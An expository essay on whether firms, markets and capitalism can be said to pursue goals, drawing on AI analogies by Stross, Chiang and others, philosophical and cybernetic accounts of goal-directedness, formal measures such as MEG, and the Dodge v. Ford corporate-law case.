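# Whether markets and capitalism as a whole pursue goals

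## The claim that capitalism wants something

People often speak as if markets and capitalism pursue goals. A newspaper reports that the markets want a cut in interest rates, or a critic writes that capitalism demands endless growth. Such statements describe an economy with verbs ordinarily used for people or animals. They could be literally true, a convenient way to predict what an economy will do without claiming that it wants anything, or plain errors that draw attention away from the people who make the decisions. The idea that capitalism has goals goes back at least to Karl Marx, who put the relentless accumulation of capital at the centre of his theory in 1867. It reached a new audience in the 2010s, when several writers began to compare companies and whole economies with artificial intelligence (AI).

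### Markets, firms, profit and capital

In a market, people exchange goods, labour or assets at prices both sides accept. A firm is an organisation that buys materials and labour and sells what it makes with them. Most large firms are corporations, which the law treats as separate persons. They can own property, make contracts and continue after their founders die.

Capitalism is harder to define, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026) reports no agreement on how to do it, or even on whether to try. Many would list private ownership of productive assets, labour hired for money wages, markets that decide where resources go, largely private investment, and production for profit. Each of these features is very old on its own, which leaves open what makes capitalism distinctive. Some theorists use the word for a whole social order, including the unpaid care work and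 political institutions that markets need in order to function. The definition matters to the question of goals because a government that restrains an industry is one part of capitalism acting on another under this broad definition, but an outside obstacle under the narrow, economic one.

Profit is revenue minus costs. A bakery that sells bread for €500,000 a year and spends €450,000 on flour, wages and rent makes a profit of €50,000. Economists often also subtract the normal return that the owner's money could have earned elsewhere. If that is €40,000, the bakery's profit in this stricter sense is only €10,000. Capital accumulation is the growth of productive wealth (ovens, buildings, machines) through the reinvestment of profit. The baker accumulates capital if she spends her €50,000 on a second oven, but not if she spends it on a holiday. Economic growth is a rise in an economy's total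 output, which can come from more workers or better techniques as well as from reinvested profit.

### Who has said it, and of what

In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross described corporations as very old and very slow AIs. He said they have overt goals, such as making electric cars or selling life insurance, and share an implicit goal of generating revenue. A company that fails to do so goes bust, or a bigger company takes it over. Stross likened this pursuit of revenue to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips and which therefore turns everything within reach into them. His account of the goal varies, though. Elsewhere in the talk, companies maximise the return to shareholders, and in his summary they have several agendas at once,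 including profit, expansion into new markets and the wishes of whoever is in charge.

Ted Chiang (2017) made a similar comparison the same month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He wrote that technology companies pursue growth and market share with "monomaniacal focus", much like the imaginary strawberry-picking AI with which Elon Musk had been alarming audiences. Chiang, also a science fiction writer, was more careful about where the drive comes from. In his account, the company has the goal and its surroundings keep it pursuing that goal. The people who run a company can presumably stop and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea, but capitalism does not reward them for asking, and it trains them to accept whatever the market decides in place of their own judgement.

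The psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected to Chiang's use of the comparison to dismiss fears about AI, but he accepted much of the comparison itself. His January 2018 reply on Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, lists capitalism among non-human optimisation processes: evolution optimises for reproductive fitness, politics for electability, and capitalism for money. A few sentences later, the optimisers are corporations rather than capitalism, a shift that is common in this literature and easy to miss.

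Quiet Babylon's earlier blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (2013) deliberately made the larger claim. It treats a whole regime of profit-seeking firms as a single AI. In its account, this AI long made its profit through innovation and better products, then discovered that it could reshape the planet to suit itself. The post presents this as a provocation, hastily put together by its own account, and doesn't explain how many rival firms would come to act as one.

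The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, welcomed what the others feared. He called the market economy "a form of intelligence" and, borrowing a term from the philosopher Nick Land, described markets and technology together as a "techno-capital machine" that produces endless growth and abundance. In his account, trade leads people to specialise, prices fall, and entrepreneurs invent new goods for buyers to spend the leftover money on. He says the machine serves people, so its purpose seems to be theirs rather than its own. He also urges his readers to propel technological development deliberately so that the upward spiral continues for ever, which suggests that the machine does not pursue growth by itself.

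Kevin Owocki, who writes for the crypto-funding organisation Gitcoin, and Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of a project on global catastrophic risk, make as strong a claim as anyone in this group. In *Aligned Economic Systems*, Owocki and Schmachtenberger (2026) call the global financial system a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an intelligence far beyond the human whose goals diverge from human wellbeing, and they say this is not a metaphor. They say its objective function (the formula for what an optimising process maximises) is the number of transactions that pass through the world's ledgers. They credit the economist Oscar Lange with a proof that the price mechanism is Turing-complete, meaning that it can in principle carry out any computation. Even if such a proof holds up, it is not evidence of what the system's goal is, just as a laptop's ability to run almost any program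 is not evidence of which program it is running.

Both men have also named other goals. Later in the same article, they write that the system optimises for returns on capital. In a recorded conversation in March 2023, Schmachtenberger said the aim was to convert as much of the world as possible into capital, according to notes published as *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*. Owocki (2026) listed growth in gross domestic product (a country's total output), shareholder returns and short-term profit in *Aligned Economic Systems*, an article he wrote alone that has the same title and date as the joint one.

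| Writer | What has the goal | What the goal is |
|---|---|---|
| Stross | The single corporation | Revenue; also profit and shareholder return |
| Chiang | The single technology company | Market share and growth of the company |
| Quiet Babylon | The market, as all profit-seeking firms together | Total profit |
| Andreessen | The market, joined with technology | Growth and material abundance |
| Owocki and Schmachtenberger | The whole system of capital | Number of transactions; returns on capital |
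| Schmachtenberger in 2023 | The whole system of capital | Accumulation |

The goal could belong to the firm, the market, or the whole system of capital, which includes firms and markets along with banks, owners and the rules they operate under. Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. A firm has a board, a budget and a plan, and an investigator can read the board's minutes, whereas a market has no minutes to read. Every firm in a market could pursue profit without the market as a whole pursuing anything, just as every person in a crowd can have a destination without the crowd having one.

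The goals also differ, and an economy can move towards one while moving away from another. If two bakeries on the same street start a price war, each hoping to raise its own profit, their total profit falls while their customers eat more bread. Revenue and profit diverge whenever a firm sells below cost; Stross mentions that Uber subsidised its drivers to put competing firms out of business. The number of transactions is the least convincing candidate. Two banks could generate many transactions by selling the same bond back and forth all day, but they have no reason to do so unless somebody profits, which suggests that they trade for the return and that the number of transactions is a result.

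### A driver, a thermostat and a traffic jam

Whether an economy has a goal depends on what "goal" means. In the full sense, a goal is an outcome towards which a system organises its behaviour, changing its means as circumstances change but keeping the outcome the same. For example, a woman driving home from work has the goal of getting home if she takes a side street when the main road is closed, then catches a bus when her car breaks down.

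A thermostat set to 20 degrees behaves as though it wanted the room at 20 degrees, and anyone who assumes it does can predict very well when it will switch the heating on and off. Closeness to the set temperature is the thermostat's as-if goal, meaning a quantity that an observer can predict the system will maximise, whether or not anything inside the system represents or wants it. The thermostat can affect the temperature only by switching the boiler on or off. If the boiler fails, the thermostat keeps signalling the boiler and never closes a window. Philosophers disagree about whether this behaviour counts as having even a very simple goal, and Daniel Dennett built a well-known theory on such cases.

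The traffic jam that the driver met on the way is an emergent regularity, a stable pattern in the whole that results from many people's choices. On a busy motorway one person brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and a wave of standing cars travels backwards for miles. The jam has a shape and a speed, engineers can forecast it, and it outlasts the stay of any one car in it, but nobody intended it. If half the drivers leave an hour later, the jam does not form, and nothing in the traffic acts to produce it another way.

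When all the participants deplore an outcome, that is good evidence that they are not controlling it, but it leaves open whether anything else is. Owocki and Schmachtenberger argue for the strong view by pointing out that nobody wants climate change and yet nobody can stop it, which they take as proof of a misaligned system. The same argument would apply to a traffic jam, which no driver in it wants or can stop.

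A pattern that no one planned may also justify describing an economy as if it had a goal. If the pattern reliably pushes some quantity upwards, an observer can predict the economy's behaviour by treating that quantity as its goal.

### Three possible answers

One possible answer is that capitalism has a goal in the same sense that the driver does. Owocki and Schmachtenberger commit themselves to something like this when they rule out a metaphorical reading.

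Another is that the goal is a useful description. Writing alone, Owocki puts "wants" in quotation marks and explains that the economy maximises returns on capital "not because it has desires" but because its structure selects for behaviour that produces those returns. This is an as-if goal, which should be judged by its predictions. But he goes somewhat beyond this when he lists resistance to being switched off or redirected among the economy's properties, since one would expect such resistance from the driver and not from the thermostat.

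The remaining answer is that it is a mistake to say capitalism has goals. On this view, only people, and perhaps their organisations, have them. Someone who holds this view can still accept that firms seek profit and that economies grow. They can also accept the account of markets that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the tradition of Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman, in which market order arises spontaneously from exchanges and consumer preferences drive it.

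The choice between the answers matters in practice because goals and by-products respond differently to intervention. A system with a goal will find new means when an old one is blocked, while a by-product disappears when its causes change. Stross mentions the ban on chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer. After the ban, refrigerant makers looked for something else to sell, but nobody looked for another way to damage the ozone layer, because that damage was only a by-product. A legislator who mistakes a goal for a by-product will block one means of reaching it and be surprised when another appears, while one who mistakes a by-product for a goal may give up on a harm that a simple rule would have ended.

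Stross's history of the car describes a case that seems closer to that of the driver. Car companies earn their revenue by selling cars, but they also need roads, suburbs and favourable laws. Where these were lacking, they paid lobbyists and, when they could get away with it, bribes. They changed their methods to keep the money coming in. This supports attributing a goal to the companies, whose managers decided to hire the lobbyists. To attribute one to the economy as a whole, we would want to see a new route to accumulation or growth open up as an old one closed, in a way that firms' separate efforts to make a profit did not already explain. A believer in the larger goal can reply that this standard is too strict, because the separate activity of the driver's nerve cells explains everything she does, and she still has the goal of getting home.

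## What it takes for a system to have a goal

A driver who takes a side street and then a bus to get home clearly has a goal, unlike a traffic jam. It is harder to tell whether firms, markets and economies have goals. Philosophers, engineers and computer scientists have developed several tests for such cases. Most are based on what a system does rather than what it feels or reports, which makes them suitable for an economy, since we can't ask an economy about its goals.

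### Predicting a system by its goals

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer works out its behaviour from its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she ignores the physics and assumes the thing will work as its makers intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring, for instance, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, she treats the thing as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, a chess player has many legal moves, but usually only half a dozen or so are any good, and an opponent who assumes the player wants to win can ignore the rest.

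Dennett holds that to have beliefs and desires is simply to be a system whose behavior this method predicts reliably and in quantity. A thermostat barely qualifies. He grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and fewer desires. But the same device, connected to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little about it is specific to temperature. If engineers gave it a way to see when occupants were shivering and let it buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, it would suit fewer other jobs, and it would be more plausible to say that its beliefs were about the warmth of that particular room.

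For Dennett, attributing beliefs and desires to a system must help us predict something we didn't already know. Otherwise the method would work on anything, a problem he raises himself with the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. If it is rational, it will stay put, and it does. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because we already knew it would stay there and chose the belief and desire to fit.

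Dennett argues that whether a system has goals doesn't depend on how much the observer knows. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street, and so have no need to talk of wanting and believing. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact motions of his fingers as he dials and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order in indefinitely many other ways with almost the same effect on the market, and a Martian who doesn't see that has missed a real pattern. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. The pattern in this example is the broker's, and Dennett's argument doesn't show that Wall Street as a whole has one of its own.

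In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett gave a more exact account of what a pattern is. A pattern is real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than a full list, whether or not anybody has noticed it. His examples are grids of 900 dots, in which black bars alternate with white ones and stray dots are scattered over them. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but the same picture can be sent as the rule "ten black, then ten white" with a list of exceptions. With enough stray dots, the list of exceptions gets so long that the rule saves nothing. In the same way, "she is going home" can replace a long list of turnings, stops and changes of vehicle. To describe a real pattern, "capitalism wants growth" would have to shorten the description of an economy, even after adding all the recessions, bankruptcies and other events that don't fit.

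A traffic jam is also a real pattern in this sense, so having a goal must require more than compression. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested a further condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. They belong together because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat seems to fail this condition, because one mechanism, a switch that closes below a certain temperature, explains everything its supposed desire would explain.

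### Searle's objection

Some philosophers think successful prediction is the wrong kind of evidence that a system has a goal. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, John Searle compared three sentences about thirst. Someone who truthfully says "I am thirsty" has a conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink. Someone who says "my lawn is thirsty" is speaking figuratively, since the lawn is only in a condition in which a person would be thirsty. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" literally means that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way.

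Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, as beliefs, desires and sentences are. Searle says that a thirsty person has intrinsic intentionality, while a French sentence meaning "I am thirsty" has derived intentionality. A lawn described as thirsty has only as-if intentionality, which he insists is not a kind of intentionality.

Searle argues that anyone who drops this distinction will have to find minds everywhere. A falling stone, for example, behaves as if it were trying to reach the centre of the earth. Dennett can reply, as he did about the lectern, that the law of gravity already predicts the fall and that attributing a desire to the stone doesn't improve the prediction. Searle's other example is harder for Dennett to answer. A pharmacology article describes the gut as a highly intelligent organ that can make decisions, because it senses the composition of food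 and adjusts its contractions accordingly. That description may well help physiologists predict what the gut will do. Searle thinks it is harmless as long as nobody takes it literally.

If treating an economy as a pursuer of growth or profit predicted its behaviour well, both philosophers could agree that it had an as-if goal. Searle would still deny that it literally wanted anything, however good the predictions were. Owocki, when he writes alone, has already conceded that an economy doesn't literally want anything. The remaining question is whether a system without feelings can organise its behaviour around an outcome, and some machines appear to do so.

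### The same end by different means

A stone falling towards the centre of the earth stops at the first tabletop it hits, whereas a driver who meets a closed road takes another route. This difference does not depend on feelings, and scientists tried to define it long before Dennett and Searle wrote. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to distinguish machines that have a purpose from machines that merely serve one. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their paper grew out of a wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

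Rosenblueth and colleagues observed that a clock runs in an orderly way but not towards any goal. A gun's owner can use it to hit a target but can also fire it at random, so hitting a target isn't part of how the gun works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different because signals from the target steer it. If it drifts to the left, the error makes it turn to the right. Engineers call this negative feedback, and Rosenblueth and colleagues held that all purposeful behaviour requires it.

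Positive feedback is not enough to give a system a goal by this standard. An amplifier that returns part of its output to its input strengthens the signal without correcting it. Similarly, a sum of money that grows by compound interest has no purpose, however large it becomes, because nothing steers it towards a particular size. Anyone who infers a goal from the way capital produces more capital would also need to find a mechanism that corrects its growth.

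A system can also have a goal and fail to reach it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, who try to carry a glass of water to their lips. The hand overshoots, corrects too far and swings in wider and wider arcs until the water spills. So a recession does not by itself prove that an economy lacks the goal of growth.

A definition that relies on signals from the goal has difficulty when the goal is absent. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected in 1959 that a cat may crouch for an hour at a mousehole that the mouse has left. In *The Structure of Science* (1961) and later lectures, the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel looked instead at the overall pattern of behaviour and identified two marks of a goal-directed system. These are plasticity, the ability to reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes,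 and persistence, the ability to compensate for disturbances along the way.

Some very simple things show both, such as a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from wherever it is released on the inside and returns there after a push. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the disturbance and the correction be independent. The push that moves the marble up the side also creates the force that brings it back, whereas a torpedo's rudder and the current that carries the torpedo off course can each change without the other.

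The biologist Daniel McShea, in *Upper-Directed Systems* (2012), kept persistence and plasticity but explained them by something larger that surrounds the system and directs it. A bacterium swimming towards food needs very little machinery, because the food forms a gradient in the water that can put the bacterium back on course wherever it strays. Chiang's picture of the technology company is similar. If McShea is right, evidence that a firm sticks to a course does not show whether its managers or the market around them direct it.

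### What a system does and what it is for

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied the study of control and feedback to organisations, took the outside view to its limit with the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does". He meant it as a corrective to official statements, and argued that there is no point in claiming that the purpose of a system is to do what it constantly fails to do. For example, a complaints office's mission statement is poor evidence of its purpose if the office has left nearly every complaint unread for thirty years.

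Scott Alexander argued against the maxim in a 2025 post, *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*. Taken literally, he pointed out, it implies that a cancer hospital exists to cure only some of its patients and that a city's buses exist to emit carbon dioxide. The hospital is trying to cure more patients than it can, and the emissions are a side effect that the bus company would be glad to eliminate.

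Checking whether an outcome persists when people try to change it helps to sort these cases. If the hospital gets a better drug, it will cure more people; it won't turn patients away to keep its old cure rate. If electric buses replace the diesel ones, the exhaust fumes disappear and the buses still carry passengers. But if the complaints office gets more staff, then new software, then a new director, and the complaints still go unread after each change, Beer's maxim begins to look reasonable, because the outcome has persisted through several attempts to change it.

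Like Beer, critics of capitalism often infer a system's purpose from its results, such as pollution or inequality. Owocki and Schmachtenberger do this with climate change. All such conclusions need the same check.

### A score for goal-directedness

Unlike these tests, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) yields a number. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed it, mainly for AI systems. The measure builds on Dennett's idea that a system is directed at an outcome to the extent that assuming so predicts its choices well.

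The running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese lies to the left or to the right with equal probability, and the mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it or away from it. The calculation begins with a guess about the mouse's goal, written as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Here the number is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

A mouse with this goal might be good or bad at pursuing it. For every average utility that a mouse could attain, MacDermott and colleagues therefore work out the most random behaviour that would attain it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) Choosing the most random behaviour keeps out any assumption about the mouse beyond how well it does. The result is a family of hypothetical mice with every possible level of success. They then take the member of the family that best predicts the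 real mouse, and compare its predictions with those of a coin toss. For a single decision, the formula is:

MEG = the maximum, over all p in the family, of the average of [ log p(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

In this formula, s is what the mouse observes, d is the move it makes and n is the number of possible moves. The term p(d | s) is the probability that a given hypothetical mouse would make that move after that observation. The average is taken over what the real mouse does, and if there are several decisions, their terms are added. For the family of hypothetical mice, the probability of a move is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the move's expected utility and β sets how strongly utility governs the choice. At β = 0 the hypothetical mouse moves at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always making the best move.

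Take a real mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The hypothetical mouse that predicts it best does the same. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50 with natural logarithms, and for a coin toss it is log ½, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the predicted probability is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the score is 0.69, the most that a choice between two moves allows. The same arithmetic gives the scores of other mice:

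| Share of moves towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The 80% mouse scores only a little over a quarter of the maximum because the score measures evidence of cheese-seeking. Ten moves by this mouse will typically shift the odds in favor of cheese-seeking over pure chance by a factor of about seven, whereas ten moves by a mouse that never misses shift them by a factor of more than a thousand.

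In the lower half of the table, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always reaches it. This is because the family includes hypothetical mice that do worse than chance (their β is negative), and the most extreme of these predicts the cheese-avoider perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result because they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance is an accident, and a mouse that misses the cheese every time isn't doing so by accident. They also mention a simple fix, which is to make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random behaviour would. Anyone applying the measure to economies needs this fix, because if rival firms reliably drove their total profit down, the unsigned score for total profit could be high.

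A system scores zero for any outcome that it cannot affect. A cock may crow before every sunrise, but the sun rises whether or not the cock crows. If the cock wanted the sun to rise, crowing and silence would have the same utility, so assuming this goal predicts its behaviour no better than a coin toss does. The score is the difference in accuracy between the two predictions, so it is zero.

Easy goals also score low. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a four-by-ten grid to reach a far corner, while a wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff. They enlarged the target area and computed the best behaviour for each size. As the target grew, the score for reaching it fell, because more ways of behaving would have reached it. The agent still scored high for the narrower goal of reaching the nearest target squares, where it always headed. Economic growth may be a similarly easy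 goal. If output would rise under almost any arrangement that lets people learn and invest, then rising output is only weak evidence that an economy is organised to produce growth.

A system's behaviour may not show whether it pursues something as an end or only as a means. Suppose a baker cares only about her family's comfort, and her work affects that comfort only through the bakery's profit. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in this case she will look at least as goal-directed with respect to profit as with respect to comfort. Her behaviour at the bakery cannot show which of the two she ultimately wants. To find out, an observer would have to see her in a situation where more profit would not make her family more comfortable, or where something other than profit would.

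Nobody could compute such a score for a real economy, because the calculation requires the ability to try out different behaviours in the system's environment, and a record of what happened is not enough. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions, so an economy could score higher than a bakery without being more purposeful.

### Agents, devices and changed consequences

*Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. A device responds to its inputs by some rule, while an agent acts to bring about a goal. The paper uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each explanation is, given the behaviour. If an observer initially considers the two equally likely, and the behaviour she sees has a probability of 0.6 for an agent and 0.1 for a device, the probability that the system is an agent is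 0.6 divided by 0.7, or about 86%. Simple goals start with a higher probability than complicated ones, so she can't make the agent explanation more likely just by inventing an elaborate goal that fits everything. Xu and Rivera point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) that the method had been tested only in small grid worlds.

Xu and Rivera offer a rival measure that also compares two origins for the same behaviour. One is picking a goal at random and then finding a nearly optimal way to pursue it, and the other is picking a way of behaving at random. The score is the ratio of the probabilities that each would produce the behaviour. They trained a program to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart in 10,000 small artificial environments, and the most informative sign was whether the system stayed where it was. Systems rated as more goal-directed tended to stay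 in place less and to keep more options within reach. This rules out the lectern, which stays where it is, but it might also count against a system whose goal is to keep something as it is.

A system's behaviour in one set of circumstances can fit a goal by luck. *Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. A baker meets this definition if he would bake something else when customers turned against white bread. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

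A thermostat fails this test. If an electrician mistakenly connects it to an air conditioner instead of the boiler, it will keep closing the switch whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. The owner would notice and call the electrician back, so the thermostat and its owner together pass. Whether an economy passes may likewise depend on whether the system includes the people who can change how it works.

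MacDermott and colleagues accept that such interventions might separate true goals from those that merely happen to fit a system's behavior in one environment. They object that Kenton's method gives only a yes or a no, and that somebody has to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them. The method has a great practical advantage for studying economies, because taxes, bans and new laws change what firms' actions lead to, so economic history contains many rough versions of the experiment.

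### How much depends on the observer

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, cast doubt on the idea that only special systems have goals. They treat a system as anything that receives inputs and produces outputs. To interpret it, an observer imagines an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour is the best possible way to succeed in that environment. They prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. An observer can always imagine an environment where success is guaranteed, which makes any behaviour optimal, even that of an inert object such as a lectern.

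Asking for a more specific interpretation still allows trivial goals. McGregor and colleagues also show that for any system without randomness, some combination of goal and beliefs makes its actual behaviour the only correct one. A doorbell, for example, perfectly pursues the goal of ringing whenever someone presses it. That is true but useless, because the goal only repeats the rule the doorbell follows. MEG has the same weakness if the goal can be about the system's own actions, since every system that follows a fixed rule then gets the top score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing goals about something else, such as where the mouse ends up.

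*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score reflects only how well a formal model fits a system, and someone has to choose the model. A mouse that runs across a grid to a piece of cheese might want cheese, that particular piece, cheese right now, or to stop being hungry, and the same run fits all of these goals. Likewise, a company's decision to close a factory may fit the goals of increasing this year's profit, raising the share price, or ensuring the company's survival.

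They also dispute what a score of zero means. In a grid without cheese, wandering is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so one could equally conclude that every mouse there is pursuing cheese. This objection is less damaging than it appears, because MacDermott and colleagues present the score as a measure of evidence and warn that a goal may exist without any evidence of it, just as the cock may want the sun to rise even though its crowing gives no evidence of that desire.

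The objection most relevant to markets is that MEG models only one decision-maker, in an environment that has no plans of its own. If there were two mice in the grid, the best move for each would depend on what the other will do, and one might even walk away from the cheese as a bluff. Game theorists have ways of solving such problems, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and a market may have millions of participants who all react to one another. An observer could avoid this problem by modelling the participants as one collective agent, but that would assume that the market is an agent, which is what is in dispute.

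Looking inside a system may not reveal whether it has a goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They interpret this as evidence that the same goal can have very different internal forms, but acknowledge that the program may have been at fault. Xu and Rivera had some success with a related method that used a language model's internal activity rather than its weights, but they were detecting how the model had been trained, which is at best an indirect sign of a goal.

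Some attributions of a goal are still better than others. Observers choose which goals to consider and what to measure, but once they have chosen, how well each goal predicts the system's behaviour is a matter of fact. Dennett took the same position on the choice between his stances. Even Rajcic and Søgaard do not reject the measures outright; they want modellers to state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

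The doorbell does show that finding one goal that fits proves little. Testing a claim about a goal requires a rival claim and a situation in which the two lead to different predictions. Suppose a bakery's wedding cakes bring in a lot of money but cost more to make than they sell for. If the bakery is after revenue, it will keep making them. If it is after profit, it will raise the price or stop, unless the cakes draw in customers for other things. If it runs on habit, it will do whatever it did last year.

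### Five tests for firms and economies

Anyone who credits a firm, a market or an economy with a goal should be able to answer these questions about it:

- Prediction: does the supposed goal predict what the system does better than other goals would, and better than an account that involves no goal at all?
- Persistence and plasticity: does the system reach the same outcome from different starting points, and does it find another route when something blocks the usual one?
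- Changed consequences: would the system act differently if its actions came to have different effects?
- Influence: can the system affect the outcome, does it push it in the right direction, and would most other ways of behaving have failed to produce it?
- Separation: when the supposed goal comes apart from a by-product or from a mere means, which of the two does the system keep up?

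## How a company gets its objective, and how far it follows it

Firms are the easiest place to start because they keep minutes and budgets. If one baker owns and runs a bakery, its objective is hers, whether that is profit or a quiet life. A large corporation has thousands of owners who never meet, a board that meets a few times a year, and managers who own little of the company. If such a company pursues profit, something has to get the people who set its prices and sign its contracts to act on that aim.

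The usual explanation and justification for a company's objective is shareholder primacy, the doctrine that managers should run a company in the interest of its shareholders. The economist Milton Friedman defended it in a 1970 *New York Times* essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He argued that an executive is an employee of the owners and should do what they want, which is generally to make as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethics. He reasoned that an executive who gives company money to a cause of her own choosing is giving away the owners' money. Friedman accepted that owners sometimes want something else, such as when they set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school. In his account, profit is the shareholders' goal, and a company has that goal only to the extent that shareholders can pass it on.

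### The charter, the board and the courts

A company's charter, the document that creates it, rarely mentions profit. Most American charters today let the company conduct any lawful business. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the court described the Ford Motor Company's purpose as manufacturing motors, automobiles and their parts.

A company gets its profit objective through the legal duties of its directors, who appoint the managers. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, directors owe their duties to the corporation and to its shareholders as a group, "in their capacity as residual claimants", as Mondaq's *Delaware Law Alert* reports. Residual claimants own whatever remains after the company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes, which is roughly the profit. The law specifies whom directors must serve but largely lets them decide what that requires.

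The Ford case shows how much this leaves open. In the summer of 1916 the company had nearly $54 million in cash and bonds and could expect to make more than $60 million in the coming year. Henry Ford, who controlled the board, wanted to pay only the regular dividend of $1.2 million a year. He planned to double the factory, build a smelter, and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The price cut alone would give up $48 million on 600,000 cars. Two minority shareholders, the brothers John and Horace Dodge, sued. The court quoted Ford as saying his ambition was to employ still more men and spread the benefits of the industrial system as widely as possible.

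The Michigan Supreme Court ruled that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". It held that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not change it. A company that obeyed this rule would have profit as its goal in the full sense.

The court's order was much milder than its principle. It made the company pay a dividend of about $19.3 million, but it lifted a lower court's ban on the smelter and the larger factory, explaining that judges "are not business experts" and that plans may take years to pay off. It left prices and wages to the directors. By the court's figures, the company could have paid for the whole expansion at once and still had nearly $30 million left, so Ford could pay the dividend and continue with its plans.

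This deference has since become what American lawyers call the business judgment rule. A court presumes that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, and it lets their decision stand if the decision had any rational business purpose. Suppose the board of a bakery chain raises wages by a tenth and explains that experienced bakers waste less flour. A court won't check whether the flour saved is worth the extra wages. The protection weakens if the directors stand to gain personally, or if they admit that they were not trying to benefit the shareholders.

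Ford came close to such an admission on the witness stand, where he gave the court the impression that he thought the company had made too much money. But his written defence had said that the price cut was only for the permanent good of the company, and that years of price cuts, from more than $900 a car, had made the shareholders rich. In *Dodge v. Ford: What Happened and Why?*, the legal scholar Mark Roe suggests that Ford's generosity served the business. Ford had a very profitable monopoly, needed cash for the River Rouge factory, and could keep production going only if his workers cooperated, so he paid them well. Telling the court that he was protecting monopoly profits would have damaged the brand with workers and car buyers. If Roe is right, Ford lost the case because he claimed a goal that his company didn't have.

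Lawyers still dispute whether *Dodge v. Ford* created a duty to maximise profit. M. Todd Henderson denies that it did, according to Legal History Blog's summary of his paper, *Henderson, Everything Old Is New Again* (2007). He calls shareholder wealth maximisation a standard of conduct for directors, not a legal mandate. The legal scholar Lynn Stout went further in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford*, and argued in a debate with Jonathan Macey, *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (2008), that no modern jurisdiction follows the rule. *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (Bainbridge, 2022) replied that it was good law in 1919 and still is.

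Much of this dispute is about what to call a duty that courts recognise but seldom enforce. The label isn't needed to predict a company's behaviour. A director who gives a business reason for a generous decision is very unlikely to lose in court, so fear of lawsuits can't be the main thing that keeps companies profitable.

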